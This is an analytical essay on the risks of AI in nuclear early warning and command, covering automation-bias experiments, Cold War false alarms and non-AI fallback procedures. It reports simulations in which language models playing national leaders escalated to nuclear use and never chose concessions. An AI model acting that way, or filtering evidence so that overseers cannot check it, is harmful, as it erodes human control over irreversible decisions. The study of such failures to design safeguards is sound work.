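Warning software has to filter its data because satellites and radars produce far more than a watch officer can read. It discards most of the data, combines the rest and passes on a summary, which may be only one sentence and a confidence level by the time it reaches a president. An officer can challenge a doubtful item in a briefing, but not one that the software left out. Psychologists call it an error of omission when a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, and an error of commission when a person follows the machine's bad advice. Both errors are hard to notice with current AI because, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?*, it often fails by producing a plausible false answer rather than by visibly breaking down.

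A list of options can settle much of a decision before anyone chooses from it. Planners write today's strike options in peacetime, when colleagues have time to object. Software that wrote options during a crisis would take seconds and rank them by whatever measure of success its designers had chosen. If the measure was the number of missiles saved from destruction in their silos, options that fired the missiles early would score best. A leader who asked for a new list would get one based on the same measure.

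Armed forces often use the time saved by faster analysis to do more, rather than to give leaders longer to decide. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which finds targets in imagery and other data, to do work with 20 people that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the 2026 war against Iran the system gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. This helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period, which gave the commanders the faster campaign they wanted. In a nuclear crisis, a staff that can finish its assessment in one minute may expect a decision in the next, and an adversary that knows this has a reason to act sooner.

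Trust is the hardest of the four to guard against, because it comes from good performance. Operators use a warning system almost entirely when nobody is attacking. After its software has correctly identified hundreds of space launches and reflections, they have good reason to believe it about those events, but not about an attack. High reliability can also make people less watchful and more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

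### Why a nuclear attack is a hard case for machine learning

Machine learning works best when there are many examples to learn from and someone can later check the answers. A program that reads breast scans, for instance, can learn from many thousands of them, and biopsies show which of its findings were right. Developers of nuclear warning software have no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack for it to learn from.

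This causes as much trouble for testing as for training. Imagine a program that reports "no attack" whatever the sensors show. It would have been right on every day since engineers built the first warning radars, and this perfect record would contain no information about whether it could detect an attack. A clean record on false alarms is more informative, but less than one might expect. If false alarms happen at random at a steady rate of *r* per year, then

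chance of no false alarm in *T* years = e^(−*rT*)

The chance of seeing no false alarms in *T* years, at an average rate of *r* a year, falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. Ten years without a false alarm therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3 a year, or one every three years and four months. This also assumes that future conditions resemble those ten years, which may not be true in a crisis, when forces go on alert, missiles leave their usual bases and someone may be jamming the radars.

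Developers can fill the gap with test launches and simulations. A test usually involves one missile or a few, whereas a large attack could involve hundreds. A simulation contains only what its builders thought of, including their guesses about another state's decoys and timing. A program trained on simulations may also learn quirks of the simulator, just as the image classifier in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example learned to look for snow instead of wolves. Testing the program on more output from the same simulator would not reveal the mistake, because even a score of 99% would show only that the program agrees with the simulator.

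An adversary makes this worse than it is in medicine, because a state planning a nuclear attack would study its enemy's warning system and try to defeat it. It might blind satellites, use decoys or launch along unusual paths. It would also keep its best methods secret until the war, so no training set could include them. Someone who wanted two other states to fight could try to make a harmless event look like an attack.

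Advice about how to respond has the same weakness as warning. League and Dawson (2026), of the US nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, note in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody has fought a nuclear war, so there are no data on how leaders would decide during one. A language model trained on public text will have absorbed decades of theory about nuclear exchanges, but that theory has never been checked against a real one.

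### Experiments on automation bias

People sometimes accept automated advice that is wrong or reject advice that is right. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft after relying partly on a faulty identification by their system. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" when people discard good advice from a machine in favour of their own judgement.

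*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) studied both tendencies in 9,016 adults from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants did a task that a junior air-defence operator might do. They looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and participants could keep or change their first answer.

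The experimenters varied three things at random: whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its answer was right. This made eight combinations, and a ninth condition had no advice.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the rise to beginners' overconfidence, since people with a little knowledge may trust AI without knowing its limits. Participants' confidence in their own ability also affected how often they changed their answer. After AI advice, those who had got every practice picture right changed their answer 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those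 who had got none right.

These rates count every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance on AI rather than automation bias alone. Greater reliance can improve answers. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that were correct rose from about half to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and separated good changes of answer from bad ones. The comparison group was 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture was enough to check the advice. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of these rounds, and the comparison group in 9.0%. When the researchers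 counted only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the estimates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

How thoroughly the adviser had been tested also made more difference to the cadets than to the public. The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The public changed theirs in 11.7% and 11.4% of rounds.

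The two groups showed similar algorithm aversion. The study reports that cadets rejected correct advice 44.4% of the time and the public 45.1%, but both figures are probably too high. The analysis seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, so there was no advice to reject. The cadets played 2,360 rounds, half of them easy, and had AI advice in 44%, which gives about 519 easy rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516 rounds, nearly the same number.

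The result for automation bias is encouraging because it suggests that military education may help, but it does not prove this. The cadets were volunteers in their early twenties, not serving officers, and the two surveys were three years apart, during which AI became far more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public. The public's score was about what guessing would produce, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own answer. Practice scores did not explain the difference between the groups in the statistical model, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

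A bigger obstacle to applying the result to nuclear decisions is that the main comparison left out the harder rounds, in which a hidden feature made the advice impossible to check. A president who receives an attack assessment cannot check it either. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser, as the cadets sensibly did, would not protect the president, because a warning program could truthfully claim extensive testing after doing well on thousands of simulated attacks. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, the kind that filtering causes, because participants never had to notice something the adviser had failed to mention.

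### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Other researchers have studied the AI adviser instead of the person it advises, by having language models play national leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two 2024 studies that drew attention to this method. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

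Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, thought that short or simple games could not show how reputation and learning affect a crisis. In February 2026 he published the results of 21 longer games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in seven scenarios that ranged from a test of an alliance to fear of a first strike. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither model could see the other's choice for that turn. The games lasted 329 turns in total, and the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

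The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw a description of each action but not the number assigned to its severity. The scoring favoured escalation, because the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities earned much less unless one side had already used a nuclear weapon. Twelve games also had a deadline, at which the side with more territory won. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% risk of an "accident" that replaced the chosen action with one that was one to three steps more severe.

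The most widely quoted result is that 95% of the games, or 20 out of 21, involved "tactical nuclear use". A game counted if either side took at least one action numbered 450 or higher. Six actions met this definition:

| Number | Action | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | Limited Nuclear Use | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 | Escalatory Nuclear Action | A nuclear attack on a military base in the opponent's homeland |
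| 725 | Expanded Nuclear Campaign | Several tactical strikes and a threat of strategic ones |
| 850 | Strategic Nuclear Threat | Aiming at major cities and demanding surrender |
| 950 | Final Nuclear Warning | Preparing a strategic strike and offering a last chance |
| 1000 | Strategic Nuclear War | A nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The actions at 850 and 950 are threats, so a game could count as nuclear use without a nuclear strike. Payne mentions three cases in which a state made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. So fewer than 20 games may have included an actual strike. The figure also does not measure how often the models chose such actions within a game.

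The paper has a second 95% figure, for the share of games in which both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses this second figure in its headline and later quotes Payne giving the first. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported simply that nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games.

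All-out nuclear war occurred in three games, but a model chose it in only one. Gemini did so on the fourth turn of a scenario whose instructions said that the side striking first would probably survive and dominate. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose less severe actions, at 725 and 950, and the accident rule raised them to 1000. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the forum LessWrong named for this two-to-one ratio, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and objects that the paper's totals mix them with the models' own choices. The objection is sound for all-out war, but it weakens the 95% figure less, because both of GPT-5.2's original choices were already above 450.

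Two other findings matter more for judging an AI adviser. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was a return to pre-crisis positions, in 6.9% of choices. Deadlines also had a large effect on GPT-5.2, which reached 450 in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may explain part of the difference. In one of these scenarios, the player was told that defeat would destroy its political system and that it had to consider "all options".

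League and Dawson ran their own game and got a very different result. AI players acted for two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute, and set their own aims for each side. They avoided war, even after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. This suggests that escalation may come from the goals a game sets. League and Dawson attribute another possible explanation to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, which is that models learn from texts that cover coercion and deterrence much more than backing down. League and Dawson could not tell which explanation was right, because they ran each version only a few times and the players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

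If goals cause the problem, it will not be limited to games. A staff officer who asks for "options to restore deterrence" has also given the software a goal, perhaps without realizing it.

These games are poor evidence of how often governments with AI advisers would go to nuclear war. In the games the model's choice took effect at once, whereas a leader can ignore an adviser's recommendation. The simulated leaders had no families, allies or generals to argue with them, and newer models have since replaced all three that Payne tested. The games are better evidence of how recommendations change with the deadline, the goal or the model. If mentioning a time limit in the prompt moves a recommendation from restraint to nuclear strikes, the advice will be most dangerous when the leader has the least time to question it. If a model never proposes a concession, the leader or a human adviser has to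 think of one.

### The case that AI would lower the risk

Without AI, advice comes from people who may be tired, frightened and reluctant to contradict their superiors. Human error put the training tape into the American warning computer in 1979, and human analysts failed to connect the photographs of the *Aleksandrovsk* in 1962. League and Dawson argue that AI in wargames should be judged against human play, not perfection. The same standard is reasonable for warning. If people misjudge alarms more often without software than with it, refusing the software reduces safety.

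Software could help most with recognising harmless events. Developers have no data on large attacks, but satellites regularly record sunlight on clouds, rocket launches and faults in their own sensors. Developers can train software on these examples to explain an alarm sooner. In the earlier example, 15 minutes of warning left the leader with five minutes. If software cut the assessment from five minutes to one, the leader would have nine. The extra time would be useful even if the software could not recognise an attack.

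AI may also be useful long before a crisis. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, suggests that the most stabilising use of AI may be to explore how crises could unfold. Leaders could learn where escalation tends to run out of control and where they could contain it. According to RUSI, the greatest strategic disasters come more from overconfidence in simple ideas of how a war will go than from pure irrationality. A planner who runs a thousand simulated crises in peacetime has time to check surprising results and discard bad ones.

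Even the crisis games offer some support for this view. In one of them, the scenario told Claude that its opponent, Gemini, might launch a nuclear attack within hours. Claude wrote that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate and that acting on a false report could start the war Claude was trying to prevent. It opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, and Gemini de-escalated in response. Claude later escalated and won, so its restraint did not last. But an adviser that questions the evidence for an attack could still help a frightened staff.

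The LessWrong essay suggests AI systems that could never start or escalate a conflict and could only act as a check on people who want to. A warning program of this kind could give reasons to doubt an alarm but could not confirm an attack or propose a strike. It would still make mistakes, and an adversary would try to make it dismiss a real attack. A state with submarines at sea could still retaliate after that mistake, but nobody can undo a launch made in response to a false alarm.

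This argument is strong for peacetime simulations and for narrow tools that explain false alarms. It is much weaker for software that assesses whether an attack is real or recommends a response, because the lack of data and the adversary's deception matter most for those tasks. The time gained would help only if the rules reserved it for the leader.

Much of the disagreement comes down to error rates. Suppose that officers working without AI mistake a share *h* of false alarms for real attacks. AI advice is wrong about a share *q* of the same alarms. The officers end up wrong in a share *w* of the cases with wrong advice, and in a share *r* of the cases with right advice. Then

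error rate with AI = *q* × *w* + (1 − *q*) × *r*

and the software helps if the result is below *h*. To take invented numbers, let *h* be 10%, *q* 2%, *w* 50% and *r* 5%. The error rate with AI is 5.9%, so the software prevents about four errors in ten. Now suppose that deception raises *q* to 20% and time pressure raises *w* to 80%. The error rate with AI becomes 20%, twice that of officers working alone. Someone would have to repeat the calculation for real attacks that people might dismiss, because software can reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other.

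Nobody has published these numbers for nuclear warning. The nearest thing to a value for *w* is the cadets' 8.3%, from a task in which they could check the picture themselves. A better experiment would randomly assign serving warning officers to work with or without AI, with officials playing the leader. Participants would see simulated attacks mixed with recorded data from past false alarms that the developers had not used for training. A separate team would design the attacks to fool the software and would also make it leave out important facts. The experimenters would count wrong conclusions and record how long people deliberated and which options they discussed. If the groups with AI made fewer mistakes even when the deception worked, and used the saved time to ask questions, that would be good evidence for the optimists' view. Missing planted errors that the other groups caught would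 be good evidence against it.

League and Dawson propose testing language models with a few hundred runs of a single scenario, using one fixed version of a model. Players would differ in whether they had a set goal or chose their own, and in whether they picked moves from a menu or wrote them freely. The test would be inexpensive and would show whether the escalation in earlier studies came from the games or from the models.

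No experiment can measure *q* for a real attack, because it depends on methods that an adversary has kept secret. Governments can measure *w*, and they can reduce it mainly by giving officers evidence that has not passed through the software and enough time to compare that evidence with the software's advice.

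## Warning and command procedures that work without AI

Officers can check an AI system's advice against other evidence only if that evidence reaches them by a separate route. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) recommends that the United States keep its early-warning systems able to work without AI, in case the AI fails or becomes unavailable. But a full fallback has to cover every step from the warning to the crews, and people may also need it when the AI is running normally but giving wrong answers.

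### What counts as a fallback

A non-AI fallback is a tested procedure that lets people assess a warning, decide, and send or cancel an order with all machine-learning systems switched off. Crews must have carried out the procedure with those systems off; a manual describing it is not enough. The systems to switch off include those that seem unrelated to nuclear weapons, such as machine learning in the equipment that carries phone calls.

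The definition allows computers. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, an investigation for the Senate Armed Services Committee, concluded that missile warning was impossible without computers and fast communications. But the programs in a fallback must follow fixed rules, and whether a program qualifies depends on where its rules came from. A program that compares measurements with thresholds qualifies if an engineer worked out those thresholds from physics, such as how bright a rocket plume should be, but not if a training procedure produced them.

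The fallback has three jobs:

- Checking a warning. An officer must be able to see what the satellites and radars detected before any machine-learning program has filtered or combined it, and to speak to someone at another post who is looking at different data.
- Reaching and informing the leader. This takes a voice link that works without AI and a person who can explain the evidence, including any disagreement between sources.
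- Sending or cancelling an order. Crews must be able to receive a message and confirm that it is genuine. A cancellation should travel as fast as an order and be just as easy to confirm.

A state can do one of these jobs well and another badly, as the best-documented false alarms of the Cold War show.

### November 1979: exercise data

On 9 November 1979 the displays at NORAD's underground headquarters in Colorado showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The computers automatically sent the same warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation had somehow crossed into the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) treats the familiar story, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, as a distortion. NORAD's commander later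 acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo. William Odom, a White House military aide, forwarded it in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that the satellites and radars had been working normally and had detected no launches. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some of this sensor data directly, so officers there noticed contradictions in less than a minute. A conference of the command centres judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, but it counts from the moment the test data appeared, which may explain the difference.

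The check worked well, but the White House apparently received two alarming reports before the correction. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, tells the story in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive. He heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, so his account is second-hand. In his telling, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back and said 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

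### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to show that its lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in a communications computer failed and began to replace some of the zeros with 2s.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes what followed. After six minutes the screen showed 2,020. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's display began to show 200, and a little later 220 that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's screen stayed clear because its data came by another route.

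Strategic Air Command phoned NORAD, whose officers had no sign of a launch. According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

Even so, the incident lasted more than half an hour. In less than two minutes, Strategic Air Command had told its bomber crews to start their engines. The Pentagon duty officer later called a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in senior commanders. Hart and Goldwater report that the officer did this to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling the conference triggered other procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was wrong. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false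 display.

NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false warnings returned despite a software change made after the first incident. NORAD immediately said that it had no confidence in the displays, but Strategic Air Command had again ordered engines started and took 17 minutes to end its alert. In both incidents, officers recognised the error quickly but took much longer to call off the response. A fallback therefore needs a rehearsed way to cancel an alert as well as a way to check one.

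### September 1983: Stanislav Petrov

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a time of high tension, when the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. The satellite system reported five American missiles. Petrov, by then retired, recalled in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that a group of radar operators had registered no missiles. But they were only a support service, and the rules required the duty officer to decide from the computer readouts. Petrov phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

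Russia Matters, a website on Russian affairs, gives two of Petrov's reasons for doubting the alert. He had been told in briefings to expect a massive American attack, but the alert showed only five missiles. Ground radars also showed no attack. Petrov told the BBC that the alert seemed suspiciously strong, because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks. He became sure it was false only after 23 minutes, when nothing had exploded. Investigators later traced the error to a satellite, Cosmos 1382.

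Petrov had much weaker outside evidence than there was in the American cases. Ground radars showed nothing, but they would also have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack, when the missiles were still below the horizon. His reasoning that a real attack would involve more than five missiles was a guess about American plans, and it would have failed against a small attack. He had to overrule the computer on this evidence and against the protocol. A fallback procedure should make this easier for the next officer by including "I do not trust this warning" among the permitted reports.

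AI could remove some of the clues that helped in these cases. In 1980 a crude fault produced random numbers and disagreement between command posts, which officers noticed. If one AI program supplied every post with the same picture, its mistakes would look the same everywhere and might look plausible. Officers could still notice that the sensors had detected nothing, but only if they had kept direct access to the sensor data.

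### How much a second alarm is worth

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the direct view matters so much. Suppose the chance of an attack on any occasion is 1 in 10,000. A sensor system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of occasions without an attack.

In ten million such occasions there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. It would also give 9,999 false alarms, because the occasions without an attack are so much more numerous. So

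chance of attack after one alarm = 990 / (990 + 9,999) ≈ 9%

Now add a second system that is just as good and makes its mistakes for unrelated reasons. It would confirm about 980 of the 990 real attacks, but only about 10 of the 9,999 false alarms:

chance of attack after two independent alarms = 980 / (980 + 10) ≈ 99%

Finally, suppose that both systems pass their data through the same AI program before an officer sees it. When something fools the program in the first system's data, it makes the same mistake with the second system's data half the time. About 5,000 of the false alarms now get a second alarm:

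chance of attack after two alarms with shared AI = 980 / (980 + 5,000) ≈ 16%

Common-mode failure is so dangerous because an officer would see the same two alarms whether the true probability of attack was 99% or 16%. The safeguards appear to confirm each other, but their agreement adds almost no evidence. Even if the second system repeated just one false alarm in ten, two alarms would mean only about an even chance of attack. For two alarms to justify 90% confidence, the second system could repeat no more than about one false alarm in a hundred.

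If the second, independent system had time to detect an attack and reported nothing, the chance of attack would fall from 9% to about 0.1%. American officers had this kind of evidence in 1979 and 1980, when their displays showed missiles that the sensors had not detected.

The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. In a severe crisis, a leader might put that chance at 1 in 100. A single alarm would then raise it to about 91%, even though the sensors would be no more reliable than before. A leader is therefore most likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis, and most needs an independent check then.

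Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America in 1979, and 69 in the first half of 1980. Four incidents in those eighteen months escalated to a Threat Assessment Conference. NORAD officials estimated that computer or communications faults also produced false information two or three times a year.

### Backups that already exist

The American practice of requiring two types of sensor to agree is one backup, but the route the data take is just as important as the sensors. In 1980 the satellites and the radars that detected submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four main command posts, which also received NORAD's analysis, and officers could compare the two. But the radars that tracked intercontinental missiles sent their data only to NORAD, so the other posts had to rely on NORAD's account of their findings.

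The repairs after June 1980 are a good model for a fallback. NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer looked like an attack, and installed a screen that displayed what it was sending to the other posts. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, the direct sensor data should be compared with NORAD's before the bombers were alerted. According to the Department of Defense, the command centres also opened permanent voice circuits so that officers could identify false displays by talking to each other. NORAD moved to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. It lacked some of the displays that helped officers assess an attack in detail, but it was unlikely to produce the same errors as the first computer.

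Several publicly documented links for reaching leaders and sending orders could work without AI. One is the airborne command posts. Hart and Goldwater expected the country to depend mainly on whatever aircraft had taken off before the first warheads landed. Another is the very low frequency radio link to submarines. It carries little data, so a crew receives a short order without the evidence behind it and cannot reply on the same link. Crews can check printed codes by eye, and a network fault cannot alter printed codes stored in a safe.

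A British submarine captain can open the prime minister's letter of last resort without a working communications link. But a prime minister who has lost contact with the submarine cannot cancel the letter, and the captain cannot learn from it why the radio is silent. Backups of this kind are good at getting an order through but do much less to help people check a warning or call off a response.

These links may not stay free of AI either. Hays notes that engineers are only now replacing many analogue parts of the American system with digital ones, which creates new vulnerabilities to cyberattack. Saalman's list of American systems that could use AI includes equipment for some of these links. An ordinary upgrade could add machine learning to that equipment, making the fallback depend on AI without anyone having decided that it should.

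### How AI can enter a backup unnoticed

Shanahan warns that errors can spread between connected systems, and wants military leaders to map how AI in conventional equipment could influence nuclear decisions. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop had a similar worry about equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. A model installed for one purpose can come to serve another as people get used to it. This could undermine a backup in at least four ways.

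An AI program that defends a network against cyberattack may block traffic that looks abnormal. A genuine launch or cancellation message in wartime could look very abnormal, because it is rare and may arrive by an unusual route. If the same program guards both the main link and the backup, one error could block both. Switching the program off would remove this danger but leave the network less protected, perhaps during the attack that made the backup necessary. The backup therefore needs its own defences, such as fixed filters and physical separation from other networks.

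AI can also choose the route a message takes when jamming or damage closes some links. The radio operators may see only that messages keep arriving. After a few years, the people who knew how to route messages by hand may have left, and nobody will notice the lost skill until the AI stops working.

The risk from AI used for maintenance is harder to recognise. If one model schedules the servicing of every emergency generator at both the main command post and the backup, and it wrongly predicts that a certain part will last another year, the part may fail at both sites. This could happen even when the model is not running, so switching it off would not help. The workshop participants thought AI for maintenance posed little danger, which seems right for a single machine.

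Writing software raises the same difficulty. An AI coding assistant can write a program that follows fixed rules and contains no machine learning. The program would meet the definition of a fallback, but it could still contain an error that the assistant introduced and the reviewers missed. Hiring different contractors for the main system and the backup would not protect against this if both used the same assistant, because it might introduce the same error in both programs.

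Switching off every AI system and running the whole procedure will show whether a backup needs AI to operate, but not whether AI left an error in a maintenance schedule or in finished code. To find such errors, engineers need a record of which tools produced each component, and people who did not use those tools must test the result. National fail-safe reviews could check both.

Warning systems had hidden dependencies long before machine learning. Two computers that share a power supply can stop together even if all their components differ. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that NORAD's headquarters still lacked the independent sources of electrical power that earlier audits had called for.

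### A House bill on checking AI targets

Some members of Congress want a separate check on AI for weapons in general. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, would make human commanders responsible for any use of force that involves autonomous weapons or AI-enabled systems. During its first five years as law, commanders and operators would also have to verify each target using a second source or data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026 with three co-sponsors, and the House referred it to the Armed Services Committee.

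*Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, from Axios, described the second source as a "non-AI source", but the bill rules out only sources that are exclusively AI-generated. A report that combined AI image analysis with one paragraph from a human analyst would probably pass. The second source has to be free of the first source's errors, and a human contribution does not guarantee that. In the calculation above, the probability after a second alarm is 99% if the second source is free of those errors and 16% if it shares them.

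The bill does not mention nuclear command, and verifying targets would not solve the problem of false warnings, because the silos on a nuclear target list would be real even if the reported attack was not. A rule for nuclear warning would have to require at least one source that no machine-learning system had filtered, combined or summarised. The rule should also have no five-year limit, because five years of use would not show whether the AI could recognise a nuclear attack.

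Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports on a separate measure, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, which would require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control of autonomous systems and prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The prohibition would keep the final decision with a person, but would not by itself give that person a second source of evidence.

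### Old systems fail too

Warning systems without machine learning produced the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, among others. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* describes another from October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon misidentified a space object as a submarine-launched missile. GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events were still occurring and that ageing components were causing maintenance problems. A supporter of AI could reasonably ask why a system with this record should be used to check or override a better one.

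Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), by the retired general Eric Wesley and the technology executive Aaron Poynton, cites a former commander who compared soldiers with software. According to the commander, the army could consider a tank gunner ready for battle after the gunner correctly identified 80% of vehicles on flash cards, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8%.

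A second warning source can be much less accurate than the first and still be worth having, because it makes different mistakes. Suppose the fallback in the earlier calculation detects only 90% of attacks and gives false alarms on 5% of occasions, fifty times as often as the main system. If its errors are independent of the main system's, an alarm from both still means a 64% chance of attack, compared with 16% for two excellent systems that share an AI program. Engineers can and should build new fixed-rule equipment for the fallback, because worn-out parts helped cause the failures in 1980.

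A more serious problem is that every safeguard adds something else that can go wrong. The false alarm of June 1980 began in a message that NORAD sent only to confirm that its lines worked. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks defence officials blamed chips and individuals for failures that came from the design of the whole command system. A fallback could have the same kind of fault, so its alarms should prompt people to look for other evidence and never start a launch procedure on their own.

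### Speed and deterrence

Wesley and Poynton argue that restraint could weaken deterrence and lead to deaths if it only slows American forces. They write about battlefield weapons and want autonomous nuclear launch to remain absolutely prohibited, but their argument could also apply to fallback procedures. An adversary that knew American officers were slow without AI might disable the AI and then attack. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar possibility in 1980, when they asked whether controllers could have handled a real attack that came after a burst of false data.

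People can easily overestimate how much time a fallback would add. In 1979, officers without any machine learning spotted the contradictions in less than a minute and reached a judgement in less than six. Part of any delay comes from waiting for the radars, and AI cannot shorten that wait. Officers can also begin the non-AI check as soon as the alarm sounds, while the AI is still working.

Some responses do not have to wait for either result. Hart and Goldwater considered it prudent to send bomber crews to their aircraft in 1980, because this helped the bombers survive and launched no weapons. A state could allow a few such protective steps on an unconfirmed warning, but require confirmation from a non-AI source before doing anything irreversible. Even protective steps carry some risk, because an adversary may see them and prepare its own forces. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid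 Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked whether a false American alert could set off a Soviet one, a US defence official would not rule it out.

A fallback can also strengthen deterrence. If a state's forces cannot operate without AI, an adversary has a good reason to attack the AI at the start of a war. That attack is much less useful if crews can still receive and confirm orders without AI.

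The objection is strongest for a missile fired from a submarine close to the coast, because a six-minute check could use up all the time available to decide. In that case, the fallback procedure would have to default to not launching, and any retaliation would come from surviving forces. A state that keeps all its missiles in silos would first have to make some of its force harder to find or destroy.

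## Keeping people able to work without AI

Crews who can carry out a fallback procedure in its first year may be unable to ten years later, even if the manual is still accurate. Once AI does the work, crews have little reason to practise the older method, and the specialists who used it every day retire. Managers also cut staff to the number the automated system needs. If the Maven targeting software had failed, the 18th Airborne Corps's team of 20 would have been too small to go back to a method that needed more than 2,000 people.

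### The ironies of automation

The standard account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She looked at industrial plants where computers ran the process and operators stood by in case something went wrong. She pointed out that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to people. Operators therefore lose the easy, everyday work and keep the rare emergencies, which are the hardest part of the job.

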